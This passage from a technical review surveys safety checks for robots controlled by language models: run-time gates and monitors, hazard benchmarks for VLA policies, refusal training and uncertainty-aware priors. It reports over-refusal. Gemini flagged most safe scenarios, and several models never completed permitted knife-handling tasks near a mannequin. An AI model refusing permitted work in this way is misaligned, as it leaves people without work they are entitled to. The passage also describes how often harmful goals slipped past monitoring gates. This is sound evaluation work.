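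The first step, selecting rules, is weak. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, the network found only 37.5% of the applicable rules, and 59.8% of the rules it selected did not apply. Picking the same number of rules by similarity of meaning found even fewer, 24.3%. The Inspector did much better. After further training, its largest version gave the right verdict on 97.7% of 390 test plans and restored 98.1% of the relevant rules missing from its input. But its full correction exactly matched the expected answer for only 67.1% of the unsafe plans it caught.

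It is unclear whether the system gets safer as it learns. The researchers ran it on five groups of ten scenes and let it learn from each group before the next. A scene counted as a success if the Inspector approved the final plan and people then agreed that it was safe and complete. The success rates were 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50%, so the last group had two more successes than the first. On a real robot arm, the system moved scissors out of the way before fetching a roll of tape, and a bottle before fetching a ball, but two demonstrations don't show how often it would notice a hazard.

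Unlike a barrier or a logical reasoner, this system can supply a missing rule. But nothing guarantees that the Inspector will notice the gap or that the new rule will be correct, because both depend on learned models. The researchers say the system does not replace formal verification or safety control of the arm's movements.

### Training a model to recognise risky actions

A guard can also judge each action without a list of rules. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains two small VLMs to classify a proposed action as safe or risky from an image, and to name the hazard. The 15,100 training pairs of images and actions, about half of them safe, vary the action and the hazard separately. For instance, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the strip is safe, and so is watering the plant when there is no strip. A guard trained on these pairs therefore has to consider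 the action and the scene together rather than flag every power strip.

EMBGuard works with little delay, but it isn't reliable. On 329 real test scenarios, its larger, 4-billion-parameter version gave the right verdict 54.3% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the same model without the training and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a balanced sample that people also judged, EMBGuard was right 50.5% of the time, close to chance, while people were right 85.6% of the time.

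EMBGuard's main advantage is supposed to be fewer false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by comparison, flagged 83.3% of the safe scenarios. In simulated household plans, Gemini caught 88.2% of the risky steps, but almost four in five of its warnings were false alarms, so a robot that obeyed them would seldom finish a task.

The explanation of a risk also affects which action a planning model chooses next. When planning models received a correct description of the risk and its source, 90.4% of their next actions matched the precautions that people had chosen. Only 28.4% matched when both the risk and the source were described wrongly. EMBGuard's larger version identified the right hazard in only 14.6% of the real scenes that it correctly flagged as risky.

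The guard does not guarantee safety, and the researchers did not test it on a physical robot. It assumes that the camera shows everything relevant, so it would miss a lit stove outside the picture. It also takes actions as text, such as "water the plant", and cannot yet check the motor commands of a VLA model.

### Gates around a general-purpose model

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests safety checks on robots that general-purpose models control directly, including models released in September 2026. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical arm. In some tasks, the instruction is harmful, such as putting a phone in water. In others, the goal is acceptable but the obvious route is not, as when a laptop lies between a cup and its coaster. The rest involve misleading notes in the scene, sudden events such as a hand reaching into the target basket, or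 facts the robot has to remember, such as an allergy.

LEASH gives the planner a written policy of 13 safety rules and checks its work at three points:

1. The task gate reviews the instruction and the camera images, and can end the task.
2. The action gate reviews each proposed movement before it starts.
3. The commit gate pauses a long movement just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

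At each gate, a fast model called Jev takes the same policy and the current images as input and outputs a safety score between 0 and 1. The harness blocks anything that scores too low. In one simulated task, the action gate rejected a route that would have carried a cup of water over a laptop, and the planner found a route around the laptop.

The table shows results without LEASH and then with it. People judged every run and counted carrying a drink over a laptop as harm even if nothing spilled.

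| Planner | Harm, simulation (%) | Safe success, simulation (%) | Harm, physical arm (%) | Safe success, physical arm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 → 0.0 | 79.0 → 80.8 | 15.4 → 0.0 | 69.2 → 84.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 → 1.4 | 72.1 → 78.6 | 38.5 → 0.0 | 46.2 → 84.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 → 5.8 | 75.0 → 79.7 | 15.4 → 0.0 | 61.5 → 84.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 → 12.7 | 23.2 → 51.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
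| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 23.1 → 0.0 | 53.8 → 84.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 76.9 → 38.5 | 23.1 → 53.8 |

Every planner did less harm with LEASH, but the physical results come from one run of each task. Even if the true rate of harm were 20% per run, a robot would have about a 1 in 18 chance of causing no harm in 13 independent runs.

It is also unclear how much the gates contributed. The planners without LEASH received no safety policy, and one of the 13 rules forbids carrying open containers of liquid over objects that moisture could damage. Guidelines alone greatly improved Gemini-3-pro's plans in CAPSafe, so the written policy could account for much of the improvement here. Zhu and colleagues decided that testing each part separately would cost too much, and examined the logs instead. According to the logs, Jev's task gate blocked only about half of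 the harmful goals in simulation, and Astra and Sol refused the rest themselves.

We cannot tell from the logs how often the gates blocked safe movements, because the robot never carried out the blocked movements. However, Jev probably rejected many good routes when it was the reviewer. In tasks where the goal was fine but the obvious route was not, Astra succeeded safely 60.3% of the time with Jev and 87.3% with GPT-6 Luna, and did no harm with either. Luna took about 12 seconds per check, compared with 1.5 to 2 for Jev.

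LEASH doesn't guarantee safety, because both the planner and Jev can make mistakes. When the weaker Luna was the planner, at least 25 unsafe actions passed the action gate. The commit gate checks only releasing and pouring, so it would not catch a cup that starts to tilt halfway through a long movement.

### What each check misses, blocks and delays

These studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures below show what kind of error each method makes and cannot rank them.

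| Method | Missed hazards | False alarms | Delay | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers with GPT-4o's rules | 1% of correct constraints missing | 40% of constraints unnecessary | About 0.02 s per command | 132 completed per hour, 120 without the filter |
| VIRF | 12.1% of unsafe tasks not refused | 20.2% of safe tasks refused | 25.5 s, against 15.2 s for the planner alone | 77.3% completed, 56.8% without it |
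| Rule library with Inspector | 2.3% wrong verdicts, both errors combined | Included in the 2.3% | Not reported | Not compared |
| EMBGuard, larger version | 45.7% wrong verdicts, both errors combined | Included in the 45.7% | 0.7 s per check | Not measured |
| LEASH with Astra, simulation | About half of harmful goals passed the task gate | Not known for movements | 1.5–2 s per check | 80.8% safe success, 79.0% without it |

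A method's delay determines what it can check. A cup moving at 0.2 m/s travels 4 mm between two corrections by the barrier filter, 14 cm during one EMBGuard check and 30 to 40 cm during one of Jev's. A slow check therefore has to finish before the movement starts, so it cannot react if somebody then slides a laptop under the cup. In LEASH the delay added only 1.7% to the total time, because the planners already took about four minutes per task.

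Brunke and colleagues avoid this problem by having GPT-4o answer all its questions before the arm moves. The barriers then enforce the answers quickly. The answers can become outdated, so the method assumes that nothing in the scene moves except what the robot is holding.

False alarms also have different effects. An unnecessary barrier makes the robot take a detour, or stops it if there is no other route. In VIRF, a false alarm can make the planner abandon the task. General-purpose models may also refuse tasks without any filter. On the physical robot arm, Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task that involved moving a knife near a mannequin's hand, with or without LEASH. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started immediately.

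### Filtering while the robot learns

None of these studies ran its filter while a robot learned by trial and error. VIRF, EMBGuard and LEASH check models that have already been trained. The rule library keeps learning, but it updates only its rule selector and Inspector, not how the robot moves. Brunke and colleagues come closest, because they also used their filter while people recorded demonstrations of moving a bottle. The share of time in violation fell from 5% to zero, so a robot could learn from these recordings without copying unsafe routes.

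Filters with handwritten rules can work during reinforcement learning. SOOPER, for example, intervenes during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) places a monitor built from temporal-logic rules between the learner and its environment to correct unsafe actions during training. Rules from a language model could in principle replace the handwritten ones.

A designer who did this would have to check whether the policy learns to rely on the filter. If the filter bends the cup's path around the laptop, the policy can earn its reward by always steering straight for the far side. If the filter is then removed after training, the robot will carry the cup over the keyboard. A small penalty for each correction would encourage the policy to learn the detour itself.

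A filter also keeps the robot from discovering that a rule is wrong. Potential-based shaping lets a robot unlearn a mistaken warning about baking trays, but a filter with the same mistake would block every attempt, so the robot would never collect the experience that could correct the mistake.

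## Does a robot policy built on a language model act on what the model knows?

A run-time filter checks a policy from outside, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model might avoid the laptop on its own, because the vision-language model (VLM) inside it may already have learned from text that water ruins electronics. In tests so far, VLA models have shown little sign of using such knowledge when they move. Further training can make them much safer, but the safety signal has mostly come from people or a simulator, so this training doesn't test whether knowledge from text can guide a robot's movements.

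### How engineers turn a vision-language model into a robot policy

Engineers start with a VLM and change its output from words to movements. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, combines the language model Llama 2 with two image encoders. It outputs each movement as seven numbers: three for shifting the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it.

The network then learns from demonstrations, which record the camera image $o_t$ and the demonstrator's movement $a_t$ at every step, along with the instruction $x$. In the simplest version, training minimises

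$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. Since the demonstrator carried out every instruction, a network that always obeys fits the data well, and it gains nothing by drawing on what it learned from text about sockets or babies. Training may even overwrite some of that knowledge, because it changes the weights that hold it.

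### The same movement with a safe or a dangerous target

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLA models recognise danger, using pairs of simulated household tasks, one safe and one dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or into an electrical outlet. The layout and required movements are as similar as possible within each pair, so a policy that can do the safe task should be physically able to do the dangerous one.

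The researchers trained four VLA policies on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks and none of the dangerous versions. They then ran each policy up to 150 times on each version of each task, and recorded three events:

- Attempt: the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
- Commitment: the gripper or the object it is moving reaches a place where completion is imminent, such as the space just above a device that the robot is about to pour liquid on.
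- Success: the robot completes the task, which in the unsafe version means that it completes the harm.

The table shows averages over the ten tasks.

| Policy | Commitment, safe (%) | Commitment, unsafe (%) | Success, safe (%) | Success, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.8 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| VLA-Adapter | 52.9 | 44.2 | 25.3 | 21.9 |
| NORA | 67.6 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| $\pi_0$ | 65.7 | 61.0 | 36.1 | 32.9 |

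On the outlet task, $\pi_0$ reached commitment in 78% of safe runs and 80% of unsafe ones. A two-point gap could easily be chance with this many runs, so the outlet apparently didn't affect how often $\pi_0$ reached commitment.

The pair closest to the cup and the laptop involves pouring liquid either into an ordinary container or onto a powered device. With the device, commitment fell from 60% to 42% for $\pi_0$ and from 32% to 17% for NORA, but rose from 31% to 37% for VLA-Adapter. The two drops might reflect some caution, or they might have occurred because policies can aim less accurately in unfamiliar scenes, as none had been trained on the dangerous combinations of objects. Testing a third version of each task, with an unfamiliar but harmless target, would help separate these explanations.

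### Failing an unsafe task is not refusing it

OpenVLA-OFT had by far the lowest rate of completed harm of the four policies, but it also completed hardly any of the safe tasks, so its low rate of harm reflects poor control of the arm. The benchmark also measures commitment, which is a better indication of whether a policy refuses a harmful task, because a robot that carries a fork to the outlet and then drops it hasn't refused. On the outlet task, NORA completed the harm slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% versus 36%) but reached commitment much more often (62% versus 46%).

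The same problem affects comparisons between stages of training. Early in training, $\pi_0$ never managed to put medication or a battery into a drinking glass. By the end it did so in 34% of runs, although every demonstration it had learned from was safe. Chen and colleagues call this hazard amplification. The early policy was harmless mainly because it could do very little, so the rise shows that it became more skilled but did not learn to avoid dangerous actions. DESPITE found a similar gap in written plans, where larger models planned much better but avoided danger only slightly more often.

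The result also held on a real robot arm. After training on safe tasks only, $\pi_0$ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones in 100 trials of each instruction. It completed the safe handovers 89% of the time and the dangerous handover to a baby 82% of the time. The baby was a soft mannequin, and the researchers had disconnected the power strip.

These experiments don't show what happened to the knowledge. When Chen and colleagues asked a VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge the cases, it caught 83% of the unsafe ones, including all the electrical ones, and wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. They suggest that training on movements may suppress or bypass this kind of knowledge. But Qwen3-VL-32B is a different, larger model than the VLMs inside the four policies, which may have had less of this knowledge to begin with. A more direct test would ask each policy's own VLM the same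 questions before and after it is trained on movements.

### Teaching a policy to stop

One remedy is to add demonstrations of refusal. Chen and colleagues used a program to generate movements in which the arm starts towards the objects but returns to its resting position before commitment. Training on equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations reduced $\pi_0$'s rate of commitment to unsafe tasks from 61% to 6% and VLA-Adapter's from 44% to 3%, without reducing success on safe tasks. On the real arm, the rate of completed harm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%.

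The researchers decided which instructions the robot should refuse and tested it on the same kinds of task. A policy could therefore do well by learning which instructions go with stopping. The remaining failures in simulation fit this explanation, because most were in tasks whose safe and unsafe versions look alike, such as handing something to a baby. One could test whether knowledge from text helps by leaving every electrical hazard out of the refusal examples and checking whether the policy still refuses instructions that involve one.

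Recordings of real accidents would make more varied training data, but filming a robot cutting someone's hand would be unethical. In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead generated videos of accidents from about 90,000 ordinary robot recordings. For each scene they used, a VLM wrote an instruction for editing the first frame, such as replacing the mug in the gripper with a kitchen knife and putting a human hand where the mug was going. An image generator made the edit, and a video generator continued the scene from the edited frame. Other scenes show a pot full of oil on a stove, or a plugged-in appliance beside a full sink. People reviewed the clips and kept 7,200.

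Yin and colleagues gave 13 robot policies 1,200 of these hazardous scenes and counted any predicted movement above a tiny threshold as unsafe. Ten policies were unsafe in every scene, and the other three in at least 95% of them. The researchers then trained one policy, WoG, on 6,000 hazardous scenes where the correct action was to keep still, together with 6,000 ordinary demonstrations. Its unsafe rate fell from 98.9% to 9.7%. Its success rate on one set of ordinary simulated tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1%, with smaller losses on others.

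This measure would rate a robot unsafe for moving the knife away from the hand and perfectly safe if it never moved. Because every test scene is hazardous, the score can't show whether the retrained WoG would also freeze when it sees a knife on an empty table. WoG may also have learned to stop whenever a picture looks edited, since the image generator had edited all the hazardous scenes and none of the ordinary ones. Testing it on scenes with harmless edits, such as a bowl in place of the mug, would show whether it did.

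A language model contributed more here than in the refusal training, since the VLM chose which household hazard suited each scene. But people had written the list of four hazards it chose from and a recipe for each one.

### Costs from a simulator

Refusal would not solve the cup problem, because the robot should still deliver the water. SafeVLA (Borong Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLA model by constrained reinforcement learning, with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, puts a wheeled robot with an arm into simulated homes with hazards such as fragile objects and dangerous equipment. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested SafeVLA on this benchmark and reported an average cost of 1.82 per navigation episode, compared with 13.2 for a policy trained without constraints. SafeVLA reached the target without a violation in 59% of episodes, and the unconstrained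 policy did so in 45%. The cost covers only the hazards that the benchmark's developers coded.

SafeVLA's robot also has to cause accidents in the simulator to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead has the robot practice in a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera will show after a given movement. The training data are 1,500 simulated recordings for each set of four tasks, and half of the recordings contain collisions. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the robot has completed the task. Another predicts from the current state and the next eight movements whether the robot will touch an obstacle.

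From each starting point, the policy makes 16 imagined attempts. Attempt $i$ then gets the score

$$A_i = A_i^r - \lambda A_i^c$$

where $A_i^r$ and $A_i^c$ are the distances of its reward and cost from the average of the 16, measured in standard deviations. Training makes the movements in high-scoring attempts more likely and updates the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ in the usual way. Scoring attempts against each other has a drawback. If all 16 are equally dangerous, every $A_i^c$ is zero, and cost has no effect on that update however large $\lambda$ is.

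The table shows how often each method completed a task without touching an obstacle. All the methods start from OpenVLA-OFT. In simulation, the obstacles were close to the target object during training (Level I), and Level II moves them farther along the arm's path. AEGIS is a barrier filter that runs on top of the policy, and WMPO trains the policy in a world model without a safety penalty.

| Method | Level I (%) | Level II (%) | Real arm (%) |
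|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0 | 43.4 | 10 |
| AEGIS | 28.5 | 30.5 | 16 |
| WMPO | 44.9 | 46.1 | 18 |
| SafeVLA | 45.0 | 49.5 | 36 |
| SafeDojo | 53.3 | 49.6 | 70 |

SafeDojo clearly outperformed SafeVLA on the layouts it had trained on, but only matched it on the new ones. Its large lead on the real arm was measured on five tasks with ten trials each. The comparison with WMPO on that arm suggests that the cost matters, because WMPO completed 52% of the tasks but touched the obstacle in most of those runs.

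The ablation results, all from a single simulated task, are less clear. Removing the contact predictor lowered safe success from 48% to 38%, while fixing $\lambda$ lowered it only to 46%. The starting value of $\lambda$ had a larger effect than either change. Safe success was 58% with a starting value of 0.2 and 26% with 0.6, probably because training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, which gives $\lambda$ little time to adjust.

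The contact predictor learned from the simulator's collision labels, and no language model judged any of the movements. The predictor gave a step with contact a higher score than one without in 91% to 97% of comparisons.

### Costs from a language model's judgement

ShieldVLA is the only one of these methods that trains a policy on a language model's judgements of danger:

1. A frozen VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores each camera frame from 0 to 1 on several short rubrics. For a small wheeled robot, the five rubrics cover how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it, whether they are in contact, whether part of it is out of sight, and how much room is left. A weighted sum gives a severity $\rho$.
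2. A logistic regression turns $\rho$ into a safety margin, $\hat\ell = -(a\rho + b)$, which is positive for safe frames. It learns $a$ and $b$ from a single label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened.
3. A safety critic learns from these margins whether the robot can still avoid harm. It is a version of the feasible value function with the signs reversed.
4. If the critic rates the policy's intended action as safe, training improves the policy's reward at that step. Otherwise, it ignores reward and pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates as safer.

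Suppose a frame scores 0.6 for closeness, 0.6 for heading, 0.3 for contact, 0 for hidden parts and 0.3 for lack of room. With the researchers' weights of 5, 4, 5, 2 and 3, the severity is 7.8 out of a possible 19. If the regression placed the boundary at 6, the frame would count as unsafe.

Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the switch in step 4 does not change the reward where the critic detects no danger. After training, the policy runs without the critic or the VLM.

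Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA in five simulated settings. In four of them, they also trained a version that used a plain collision signal instead of the VLM's scores. Each cell gives the average cost per episode, then the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded without a violation.

| Setting | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA, collision signal | ShieldVLA, VLM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 2.66, 22% | Not tested | 1.30, 32% |
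| Small wheeled robot | 14.6, 34% | 2.80, 31% | 6.90, 54% |
| Navigation in homes | 1.82, 59% | 1.60, 65% | 1.44, 68% |
| Fetching in homes | 8.98, 34% | 7.14, 60% | 5.50, 49% |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 13.4, 34% | 1.20, 25% | 3.50, 45% |

According to the paper, ShieldVLA lowered cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. The success-rate figure matches these results, but the cost figure doesn't. The cost reductions range from 21% to 74% and average 47%, or 55% if one adds up the costs before calculating the reduction.

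Most of the reduction in cost doesn't depend on the language model. In the four settings with both versions, the collision signal lowered cost by an average of 51% compared with SafeVLA, and the VLM's scores lowered it by 47%. The scores improved success more, especially for the wheeled robot and the arm. Tayal and Nambi explain that a collision signal gives no gradual warning as an obstacle gets closer, so the critic becomes too cautious and keeps the policy away from places it needs to reach. The switch between reward and safety also helped. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the switch with a penalty based on the same critic, the wheeled robot's success fell from 54% to 33% and its cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80.

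The VLM also judged danger poorly. For the wheeled robot, it scored an unsafe frame worse than a safe one in only 51% of comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. This rose to 61% after a larger VLM proposed two more rubrics. In the homes it was 55%. Both tests are harsh, because the first concentrates on difficult frames and the second treats every frame of an unsafe episode as unsafe. But a policy trained with a smaller VLM reached 56% success and a cost of 7.59, close to the larger model's results, although the smaller VLM scored only 50% to 55% on the difficult frames. A run with a constant score, like the control that Tetteh and Fleming used for frozen CLIP scores, would show how much the judgements contribute.

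The best evidence for a language model's knowledge of hazards comes from the simulated homes, where the rubrics cover sharp items, hot surfaces, electrical equipment and fragile objects as well as tight corners. The two tasks there, navigation and fetching, are also the only settings where the VLM's scores led to a lower cost than the collision signal. For navigation, the difference of 0.16 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.23 between training runs. For fetching, the difference is 1.64, compared with a standard deviation of 0.58, though the robot also succeeded less often.

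Even in the homes, people wrote the questions that the VLM answered, and none was about water held above a laptop. Adding that question wouldn't be enough, because the regression learns how much weight to give the VLM's scores from episode labels that come from the simulator. If the simulator doesn't count a wet laptop as harm, it would label episodes "safe" even when the VLM had correctly flagged the danger, and the regression would learn to discount the warning.

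## What should a robot do when the language model may be wrong?

Experience corrects a language model's missed hazards more readily than its false alarms. If the model wrongly rates the route over the laptop as safe, the robot will use it, and spills will eventually correct the estimate. If the model wrongly rates the route over a baking tray as dangerous, the robot will avoid that route and learn no more about it than if a filter had blocked it.

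Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They used it to explain why people and organisations can seem risk-averse when they have only learned from a biased sample. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the argument to learners that choose an option less often when it looks worse. An action prior that makes a robot take a route rarely, without ruling it out, can therefore also leave a false alarm uncorrected.

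### What it takes to correct a mistake

Suppose the language model puts the chance of a spill on the keyboard route at 1%, but the true rate is 10%. The robot gives up the route once its own estimate reaches 5%. A Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate, lets the robot treat the model's estimate as if it were earlier experience. If the prior has mean $m$ and counts as $n_0$ observations, then after $n$ trips with $k$ spills the estimate is

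$$\hat p = \frac{n_0 m + k}{n_0 + n}$$

With $n_0 = 100$, the robot starts as though it had already seen one spill in 100 trips. After 80 real trips and 8 spills, its estimate is $(1+8)/(100+80)$, or 5%. With $n_0 = 10$, the estimate reaches 5% after about 8 trips. The language model's answer is equally wrong in both cases, but the robot with the larger $n_0$ spills ten times as much water before it stops.

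| Model's estimate (%) | True rate (%) | Weight of the prior ($n_0$) | Trips needed to reach 5% | Average spills on those trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.125 |

Correcting the false alarms in the last two rows would involve far fewer spills. But the robot never makes the trips needed to correct them, because its estimate starts above 5%.

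A light prior has a drawback as well. If the model's estimate of 1% is right and $n_0$ is 10, a single spill in the first 12 trips raises the robot's estimate to at least 5%. About one robot in nine will have such a spill, abandon an acceptable route, and never find out that it was unlucky. With $n_0 = 100$, reaching 5% would take five spills in the first 20 trips.

### Who sets the weight?

The language model can supply both an estimate and the weight to give it. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model was given a description of someone who was very certain that a coin usually lands heads, and it produced a Beta distribution with a mean of 90% and the weight of 20 tosses. Eight heads in ten real tosses then lowered the mean only to 87%.

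This works only if the model's stated confidence is justified, which it usually isn't. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time and found that the ranges contained it far less often. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) likewise found that the models' moderately informative priors were often too confident. In the spill example, overconfidence makes $n_0$ too large, so the robot has more accidents before it revises its estimate.

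The alternative is to let the data determine how much weight to give the language model's estimates. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested this on statistical problems such as predicting house prices, using estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This cut the harm from wrong estimates, measured against a default prior centred on zero, to about a quarter. On 18 further problems, the models' estimates helped on six and hurt on four. An all-or-nothing test of whether to trust the model accepted a harmful prior, while a mixture of priors was safer.

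A mixture would also help the cup-carrying robot. Suppose the designer gives 90% of the weight to the model's prior (1%, worth 100 observations) and 10% to a more pessimistic one (10%, worth 10 observations). The robot's first estimate of the spill rate is 1.9%. After two spills in 20 trips, the pessimistic prior has gained enough weight to raise the estimate to 5.7%, while the model's prior alone would give 2.5%. If the robot instead spills once in 100 trips, the estimate ends up near 1%.

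Even so, a robot finds out that its prior underestimates danger by having accidents. The designer could gather some of this evidence with less harm by checking the model's estimates for mild mishaps, such as spilling water on a bare desk, and using the results to choose the weight $n_0$ for serious ones. That would help only if the model is about as reliable for serious mishaps as for mild ones.

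### Scaling advice by the model's uncertainty

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, adjusted the weight at every step:

1. A small language model, BERT, reads a description of the scene several times. Each time, a random 10% of its internal units are switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.
2. A program averages the resulting probabilities for each action.
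3. It computes the entropy $H$ of the average, scaled so that 0 means certainty about one action and 1 means an even spread over all of them.
4. The robot draws its action from a blend of the model's advice and its own policy:

$$P = (1 - H)\,P_{\text{LLM}} + H\,P_{\text{agent}}$$

They tested this in a gridworld where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with a more accurate adviser and a larger grid. Both teams compared the approach with gradually reducing the advice on a fixed schedule.

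| Method | Area under the reward curve (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison) | Success, 4×4 grid (%) (Bhatta and colleagues) | Success, 8×8 grid (%) (Bhatta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy weighting with dropout | 4,319 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Advice without dropout | 4,240 | 94.0 | 72.3 |
| Advice that fades on a schedule | 2,978 | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| No advice | 938 | 5.9 | 0.0 |

Dropout made a difference of less than 2% in the first study and a large difference in the second, but each team used only one random seed. Neither gridworld contained a hazard. The advisers had also learned from a planner's best moves, which they reproduced 90% and 99% of the time, so the tests mostly show that an agent benefits from continuing to use a good adviser.

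A model that is wrong but confident is a bigger problem. Suppose the model gives the keyboard route a probability of 98% and two other routes 1% each. The scaled entropy $H$ is then 0.10, and the robot takes the keyboard route on at least 88% of trips. More experience does not change this, because the formula depends only on the model's confidence. In Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's 4×4 grid, $H$ exceeded 0.5 for 80% of the wrong suggestions, so the other fifth still had at least half the weight in the robot's decisions. They also found the model more overconfident in a smaller, easier grid.

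Fading the advice on a schedule guarantees that the robot eventually relies on itself, but it ignores what the robot has tried. A robot that has made 10,000 trips without going near a laptop has learned nothing about laptops, so it still needs the warning. Lowering the KL weight $\alpha$ over time would have the same flaw. The Beta prior avoids this flaw because its share of the estimate is $n_0/(n_0+n)$, where $n$ counts only trips on the route being assessed. For the same reason, a false warning keeps its full weight for as long as the robot avoids that route.

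### When every answer contains the same mistake

Both dropout and the repeated questions of Lin and colleagues use disagreement among answers as a sign of doubt, so neither can expose a mistake that every answer shares. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a model's wrong default answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as that answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that a standard measure of disagreement scored 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than chance (0.5), and 0.88 on errors that varied between samples.

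Reasoning before answering can make a language model more likely to repeat an error when asked the same question again. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with reasoning on and off, leaving everything else unchanged. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so a designer shouldn't switch it off, but asking again is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

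Asking a different model is of limited help because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In Zou and Liu's study, errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased questions and models from two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one.

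If errors about hazards were similarly correlated, treating the answers as independent would be dangerous. With a correlation $\rho$ between errors, $K$ answers contain as much information as

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\rho}$$

independent ones. For 20 answers and $\rho = 0.95$, this is 1.05. Suppose a designer counts each answer as ten observations. The prior then weighs 200 observations instead of about 10, and a robot with the mistaken 1% estimate needs about 160 trips and 16 spills to correct it, instead of about eight trips.

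Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the model, such as answers from people or the recorded accidents that PROCO checks its cost function against.

### Asking a person

KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*, uses people's answers to decide when a language model is sure enough to act. In their main example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method relies on conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency:

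1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and a program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, $\hat f(y)$.
3. Beforehand, people label the correct option in $N$ calibration scenarios. Each scenario gets a score of $1 - \hat f(y)$ for its correct option, so a high score means the model gave the right answer little credit.
4. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$. The cutoff $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, counting from the lowest.
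5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

With 400 scenarios and $\epsilon = 0.15$, the cutoff is the 341st lowest score. Suppose it is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.25, both qualify, and the robot asks which one to use.

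The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(y_{\text{correct}} \in C\bigr) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $C$ is the set of options the robot keeps. It holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a poor model produces larger sets and more questions. For tasks with several steps, each calibration score uses the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues also tighten $\epsilon$ slightly so that one calibration set can serve many new situations with 99% confidence.

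The proof assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. To turn it into a guarantee about completed tasks, Ren and colleagues also assume that people answer correctly, that the text describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

| Test on a real robot | Target (%) | Correct plans (%) | Completed tasks (%) | Steps with a request for help (%) | Completed without any help (%) |
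|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | 75 | 76 | 74 | 58 | 38 |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85 | 87 | 76 | 67 | 51 |

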